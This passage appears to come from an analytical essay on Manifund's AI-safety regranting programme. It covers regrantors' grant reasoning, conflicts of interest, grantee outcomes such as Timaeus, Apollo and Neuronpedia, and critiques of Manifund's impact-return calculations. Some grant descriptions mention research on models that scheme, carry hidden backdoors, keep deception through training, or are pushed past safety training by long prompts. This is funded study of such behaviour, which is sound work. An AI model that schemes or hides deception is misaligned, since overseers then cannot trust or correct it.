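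Becker wrote the most demanding of the newer explanations, about Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney. By then he worked at METR, which measures AI systems' abilities by how long human experts need for the tasks the systems can complete. Lyptus had applied METR's method to hacking, using ten security professionals for the human comparison. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus said it had spent its two earlier grants from Becker, $73,000 in total, and asked for $100,000 to keep going for two months.

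Becker praised the careful time estimates and the write-up for not overclaiming, but guessed that the newest models would solve all of the tasks. He wanted much harder tasks and more use of AI to do the work. He also told Sean Peters, the founder, to ask for more money, because repeated fundraising wasted time for both of them. Peters replied with plans costing $300,000 and $600,000. Becker then added $50,000, the last of his budget, and contacted other funders.

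A founder can use criticism this detailed, and Becker could offer it because he and his colleagues knew the method well. He said his colleagues had heavily influenced his view. However, METR staff were judging work that extended METR's own approach. Becker also did not mention a second line of research that he had funded and Lyptus had shelved, though the proposal disclosed it.

Hobbhahn, by contrast, told applicants that he intended to spend less than five minutes on each grant. He offered grants, usually of $1,000 to $20,000, for research on testing AI models and on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. For one $3,000 grant he wrote that he had not checked the person running the project, and for another that he had no evidence beyond the proposal. He limited a third to $2,000 because he did not know whether the researcher could work quickly. These grants often fund a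 topic more than a person, which reverses Manifund's maxim.

Such quick decisions make sense when the sums are small and further money depends on results. Hobbhahn gave one software developer $10,000, then another $10,000 after a good first month. He was less consistent about scope, giving Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, even though he said it was outside what he had meant to fund and that institutions ought to pay for it. His evidence was that he and the researchers he mentored liked its venue.

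Abramovitch's method had hardly changed since 2023. After a 45-minute call with Krishna Patel, he gave $24,110 to her research on isolating a language model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He found her very smart and was impressed by how clearly she explained her aims and measures of success. He had no major reservations and expected the grant to turn out like the one he had made to Bloom.

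### Chen as operator and regrantor

Chen made about 30 grants in the same period, totaling roughly $90,000, with none above about $10,000. Many were first offers or small additions meant to encourage others. His writeups often discuss more than the applicant's merits. In his case for the Asterisk fellowship, for example, he argued that training writers could matter more than the posts they produced, and mentioned that Manifund itself had struggled to find good writers.

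In a Manifund writeup recommending $1,500 for Rachel Shu's attempt to build a company run by AI, he also disclosed that she had been a close colleague and, for some time, his housemate. He was less interested than she was in demonstrating frightening abilities, and more interested in whether the company could make a profit.

Even after the dispute at launch over staff budgets, Chen both ran the platform and made grants through it. On the page for AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, he approved the project and contributed his own regranting money in the same comment. His grants are small, which limits the harm a biased choice could do, and disclosing them helps readers judge his choices. But neither provides an independent check on his decisions.

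### A written refusal

Applicants who don't get a regrant can usually learn little about why from the public record. An exception came in August 2025, when Michaël Trazzi asked for $40,000 to post short clips about AI safety on TikTok and YouTube for 20 weeks. Nanda gave $8,000, and Chen and Kidd gave smaller amounts. On Manifund's page for *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, Abramovitch asked whether posting one to three clips a day was really full-time work worth $100,000 a year.

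Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts and another two or three editing. This did not persuade Abramovitch, who was unsure how much good the clips did per dollar but felt confident that students or people in cheaper countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. He objected to paying charity workers the most they could earn elsewhere, and apologised for singling Trazzi out over a problem he saw across the field.

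Trazzi replied that someone new would need months to build an audience and might fail. He added that few people understood both AI and short videos. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, agreed that the work was highly skilled and ranked Trazzi among the top five of about 100 people he had talked to. Chen thought people in effective altruism should probably earn more, and saw no need for funders to agree on one right answer. Richardson had doubts about the salary but gave a small amount.

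The channels drew about 5 million views in the first four weeks, more than twice Trazzi's best-case forecast. That counts in his favour, but it doesn't show whether someone else could have done the job for less, which was Abramovitch's main objection. Another commenter noted that some of the most popular clips had little to do with safety.

Abramovitch, with help from Chen, later measured the value of such videos in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* He multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the audience, the clarity of the message and its agreement with his values, then divided by cost. Good channels scored between 150 and 300 per dollar, and Trazzi's short videos scored 18.

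Trazzi said that the viewing time had been underestimated by a factor of about ten and that the cost should be $8,000, for the four weeks on the grant. These changes raised his score to 389. Abramovitch reasonably insisted on also counting Trazzi's earlier unpaid weeks, which brought the cost to $26,000, because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. Even at that cost, Trazzi's viewing figures would give a score of about 120, lower than the good channels but far above 18. The argument had moved from salaries to data, which was more useful, and it happened because Abramovitch had been willing to refuse in public.

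### CaML and the Falcon Fund

Three months after questioning Trazzi's budget, Abramovitch gave $20,000 to CaML, which tries to make AI systems care about animals. His two-sentence case for the grant listed no reservations. He then disclosed that he sat on CaML's board and had helped write the proposal. Richardson's objection to Hendrycks's grant applies here too, though the sum was much smaller and Kidd independently added $10,000. Abramovitch's disclosure was admirably complete, but the proposal, the decision and the writeup all depended partly on him.

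In *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (April 2026), Abramovitch and Austin Chen announced a new fund for animal welfare, with a particular focus on how AI will affect animals. Abramovitch runs it without a salary. They aimed to raise $2 million, make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week, and publish their reasons for each grant.

Manifund's *Falcon Fund* page uses Abramovitch's public record as a regrantor to appeal to donors. It names Apollo and Timaeus among the projects he backed in 2023 but omits that he gave only about $10,000 to each, though donors can find the amounts on his Manifund account. His record also brought him work as a reviewer. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* (2026) reports that the organisers of a new $1 million round of AI safety grants recruited him, Kidd and Leech as its first reviewers.

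The Falcon Fund's first writeup uses the same headings as the writeups for Manifund's AI safety grants. Abramovitch gave $20,000 towards training data meant to teach AI models to reason well about animal welfare. He knew of no other funder who would pay for it, but doubted that work on this scale would have very large effects on models. He said the money would pay people to create the data, but Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation* page describes it as general support for the residency programme behind the project.

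Abramovitch wrote "N/A" under conflicts of interest. Jasmine Brazilek then commented that CaML was also part of the effort. Abramovitch may not have known this when he filled in the form, or may have left CaML's board by then, but readers who remembered his earlier disclosure had reason to ask whether he had a conflict.

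## What became of the grantees, and what that says about the judgements

By late 2026 the first grants were more than three years old, so readers could compare what regrantors had expected with what happened. Several grantees had done very well, and Manifund cites them, especially Timaeus, when it raises money for regranting.

### Timaeus

In their 2023 proposal, the researchers who founded Timaeus expected to know within six months whether their idea about phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training, was worth pursuing, and to have new alignment techniques within two years. Abramovitch hoped the project would lead to an organisation, and the researchers announced Timaeus two months after the grant.

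The research itself had more mixed results. Timaeus reported phase transitions in very simple models in its 2024 request for more money, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Larger models developed in stages without sharp transitions, though the team thought its theory still applied. The team had also learned to estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how far a network's weights must move before its behaviour changes meaningfully, using a new technique that was ready on time.

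Gleave praised the team's work but said he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge it. He was wary because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that his organisation might earn some rent if Timaeus grew.

Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, about 12 per cent. It had planned four projects, and Jesse Hoogland's closing report in August 2026 went through them:

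| Planned project | Result |
|---|---|
| A safety test based on a model's internal workings | Team did not publish the main study; some ideas went into another paper |
| Detecting hidden backdoors in models | Not built; someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
| Why training may hide deception instead of removing it | A position paper, and applied work that continues |
| How long prompts full of examples defeat safety training | Not done; team studied related questions elsewhere |

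Hoogland blamed the shortfall in funding and changes in priorities. Other funders kept Timaeus going, so readers can infer little from the results about what the $80,680 bought. The final report, which Hoogland had promised for April 2025, came 16 months late but was unusually candid.

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders also included people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to use AI to speed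 up alignment theory and to combine that theory with rigorous experiments. The announcement does not mention developmental interpretability, the idea that the regrantors paid Timaeus to test. The grant is good evidence that Coefficient Giving trusts the people, but much weaker evidence that the original idea was right.

### Bloom and Neuronpedia

Abramovitch rated his grant to Joseph Bloom "10/10" while the work was still under way. Around the same time, Bloom wrote in his Manifund progress report that he couldn't claim to have made much difference to alignment or interpretability. He had studied a small model that acts in a grid world, partly because he had expected language models to be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. Some researchers told him that his slow progress might be a reason to change course.

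With his funders' agreement, Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders and wrote software for training them, which he released as SAE Lens. Interpretability researchers now use it widely. Bloom went on to lead work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Abramovitch was right about Bloom but wrong about the original project, which he had called a natural next step. Letting Bloom abandon it may have been as valuable as the decision to fund him. Neel Nanda also supervised Bloom, and Lightspeed funded him for another six months, so the Manifund grant deserves only part of the credit.

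Austin Chen's $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia followed a similar course. Johnny Lin had built an online game in which players explained what individual neurons in a language model respond to. On the page for Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen praised the polished site and Lin's record of finishing apps. But he had little sense of whether the game would help with AI safety, and he invited regrantors with technical expertise to comment.

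Lin dropped the game within months and, with Bloom, turned the site into a research tool. By February 2024 he had used up his grants and was paying for it himself, until the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used the tool, and Chen calls the grant one of his "most prescient". Chen was well qualified to judge Lin's skill at building software and judged it correctly, but the use that made Neuronpedia important came later. The two successes are connected, because Bloom's work gave Neuronpedia its new purpose.

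### Apollo, Long and ChinaTalk

Abramovitch was willing to bet that within two years Apollo Research would have outperformed most grants per dollar, though he admitted this would be very hard to measure. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about forty, built early tests for scheming and examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, before the regrants, and Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700. Abramovitch had been puzzled that Open Philanthropy did not cover the whole budget at the start, but it evidently had not rejected Apollo. Its support also means that Manifund made less difference, and Manifund concedes that this grant is "less exciting" than some of the others.

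Abramovitch had also hoped that early donations would help Apollo remain a non-profit instead of becoming a company that sells audits. By 2026 Apollo had a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Manifund estimates that this company raised about $20 million and counts that as a tenfold return on the regrant.

Becker's $7,200 grant to Robert Long is the clearest case of a writeup matching an outcome. On the page for Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker estimated that publicity, job applications and fundraising took up nearly half of Long's time, and he based the grant on $60 an hour for that time. He also thought Long should consider whether to start a research group. Becker disclosed that they had shared a house for a couple of months.

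Long reported on Manifund that the grant was "absolutely clutch". He had finished a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's reports about itself could help show if it matters morally, and other work followed from it. He had already started the paper before the grant, which gave him time to work on it, as Becker intended. About a year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Eleos has raised more than $2 million and evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It still had a team of three when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Long in November 2025.

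ChinaTalk's newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers at the time of the first regrant to 51,000 in 2025, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff. The grant let ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. Coefficient Giving later funded ChinaTalk too, although Becker had argued that philanthropists were scared of the subject. Becker may have found a good project early, but the growth in readers doesn't show whether ChinaTalk has improved policy.

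### Grants with little to show

Lisa Thiergart's project, *Activation vector steering with BCI*, raised only about $30,000 of its $244,000 budget, most of which was for salaries and the taxes on them. She expected to settle the project's future by the end of March 2024, but the public record does not show how it ended. Her Manifund account still showed no withdrawal or return of the money in April 2025, and the project page had no closing report in March 2026. Abramovitch had remained "bullish" on Thiergart, whom Manifund made a regrantor in 2025.

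Abramovitch expected his $8,500 grant to Kunvar Thaman to lead to a place at MATS or a similar programme. In December 2025 the page for Thaman's *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders* still listed the grant as active and had no results. Thaman may have done good work without reporting it, but donors can't learn from this grant without a record of its outcome.

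Some grants had more ordinary results, between the famous successes and the pages with no updates. Lovis Heindrich, another Manifund grantee, planned to look for circuits inside a language model. He instead tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders still work in new situations, and a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepted his paper. Many research grants have roughly this kind of result, but fundraising posts rarely mention them.

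### The 53-fold return

In its post on the timing of donations, Manifund treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up. Donors gave Timaeus $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, because Geoffrey Irving, another founder, may deserve much of the credit. That $32 million is 53 times what donors gave in 2023. On this basis, the regrantors' share would be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme's total budget to date of $5.2 million.

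Manifund says it treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that donors buy the same amount of "impact equity", an imaginary share in the organisation's good results, every year. Under these assumptions, an organisation that raises 53 times as much must be worth 53 times as much.

The result depends heavily on these choices:

| Assumption | Value of the 2023 stake |
|---|---:|
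| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit for $160 million | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 20% (Manifund's figure) | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 20% of the $108 million base | $5.2 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of $160 million | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 20%, and new donors dilute earlier ones by a fifth each year | $3.9 million |

The last row matters because start-ups usually issue new shares when they raise money, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. Manifund's calculation leaves out this dilution, although Timaeus raised money in 2024 and 2025 before the Resolution grant in 2026. If donors in each of those three years had bought a fifth of the organisation through new shares, the 2023 donors would have kept only about half of their original stake.

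Even a perfect calculation of this kind would measure the wrong thing. Investors pay more for a company when they expect larger profits, but a charity may raise more because its work costs more. Resolution plans to buy a lot of computing power and pay salaries well above non-profit norms. It also says that funding for AI safety is growing quickly, which would raise the apparent return on almost any early grant to a group that survived. The $160 million reflects what one large funder expects from future research, not how much Timaeus has discovered or whether its work has made a catastrophe less likely.

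The calculation also credits the regrantors with a share of everything that followed, as if Timaeus might not have existed without them. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. Hoogland said the grant let the team start months earlier, so its counterfactual value is mainly that earlier start, plus any help it gave with later fundraising. Manifund makes a good case that a few months matter a great deal when AI is advancing so fast, and this more modest argument is easier to believe than the 53-fold return.

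### Reasoning from a list of successes

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is "hits-based", meaning that donors accept many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. A few hits can justify the total spending, and if one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, Thiergart's idle $30,000 would hardly matter. But those hits wouldn't show that regrantors chose well, because with enough grants in a growing field, some will go to future stars by luck.

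Manifund counts 331 grants to 201 projects by 22 regrantors. *Regranting in 2026* presents seven of those projects as top hits, with Bloom's and Neuronpedia's under one heading. By Manifund's figures, the seven received about $741,000, roughly 15 per cent of all the money. Manifund asked the AI system Claude to rank the grants in retrospect, then used Claude's first five choices and its eighth without explaining why it skipped two. It linked to the full ranking and a list of every grant, so sceptical donors can check the rest. Still, Manifund chose these examples for a fundraising post after seeing the results.

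Hoogland believed that regrantors' public support helped Timaeus win later grants. If so, those grants aren't independent evidence that Timaeus deserved the support, because a well-known regrantor's endorsement could also help a weak project win grants.

A shared grant makes every contributing regrantor's track record look better, regardless of how much each gave. In its list of possible regrantors, Manifund (2026) cites Timaeus as a credential for Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and Abramovitch. Hubinger was the main funder, while Abramovitch supplied 7 per cent of the regrantors' money.

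A more serious problem is that regrantors rarely wrote about the applicants they turned down. Without knowing how those applicants got on, readers can't tell whether regrantors choose well. Abramovitch's criticism of Michaël Trazzi's budget is one of the few exceptions, and Manifund now suggests Trazzi as a regrantor. Because many applicants post their proposals before anyone funds them, a researcher could follow up the unsuccessful ones and compare them with similar projects that received money. This would be better evidence than a list of winners, though it wouldn't be a fair experiment, since the money itself helps people succeed.

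### How Manifund uses track records in 2026

Manifund wants "more of a feedback loop", in which regrantors who judge well get more money to give. If it raised $2 million, it would give $50,000 to each of the more than 30 people on its list of regrantors, some of whom had not yet agreed to take part. Under a more ambitious $5 million plan in *Regranting in 2026*, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

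So far Manifund's feedback on its regrantors seems to be mainly positive. Manifund says it is happy with every past regrantor, with one joking exception, and would welcome them back. It lists AI Frontiers among Dan Hendrycks's credentials, although Richardson had used the AI Frontiers grant as an example of a poor fit for regranting. Manifund has also proposed giving extra money during the year to regrantors who make "exciting grants", which means judging them long before the results are known.

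Some successful grantees, including Hoogland, Long, Schneider and Bloom, may now become funders. The theory is that good founders recognise other good founders and know promising people. That is plausible, but doing good research is a different skill from choosing other researchers to fund. Resolution will also have a small regranting budget, so one early regrant may influence many later ones.

A commenter on Manifund's timing post proposed rewarding early funders more directly. When a large funder backs a project, part of its grant would repay the small funder who backed it first. This would discourage funder chicken, where each funder holds out in the hope that another will pay. But it would also reward small funders for predicting what Coefficient Giving will like, which is useful only to the extent that Coefficient Giving chooses well.

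Becker's worry that a regrantor's early grants look unusually strong applies to any system that uses those grants to decide who gets a larger budget. If the worry is justified, it is a reason to add new regrantors rather than give existing ones much larger budgets, unless the existing ones can show that their later choices are as good as their first.
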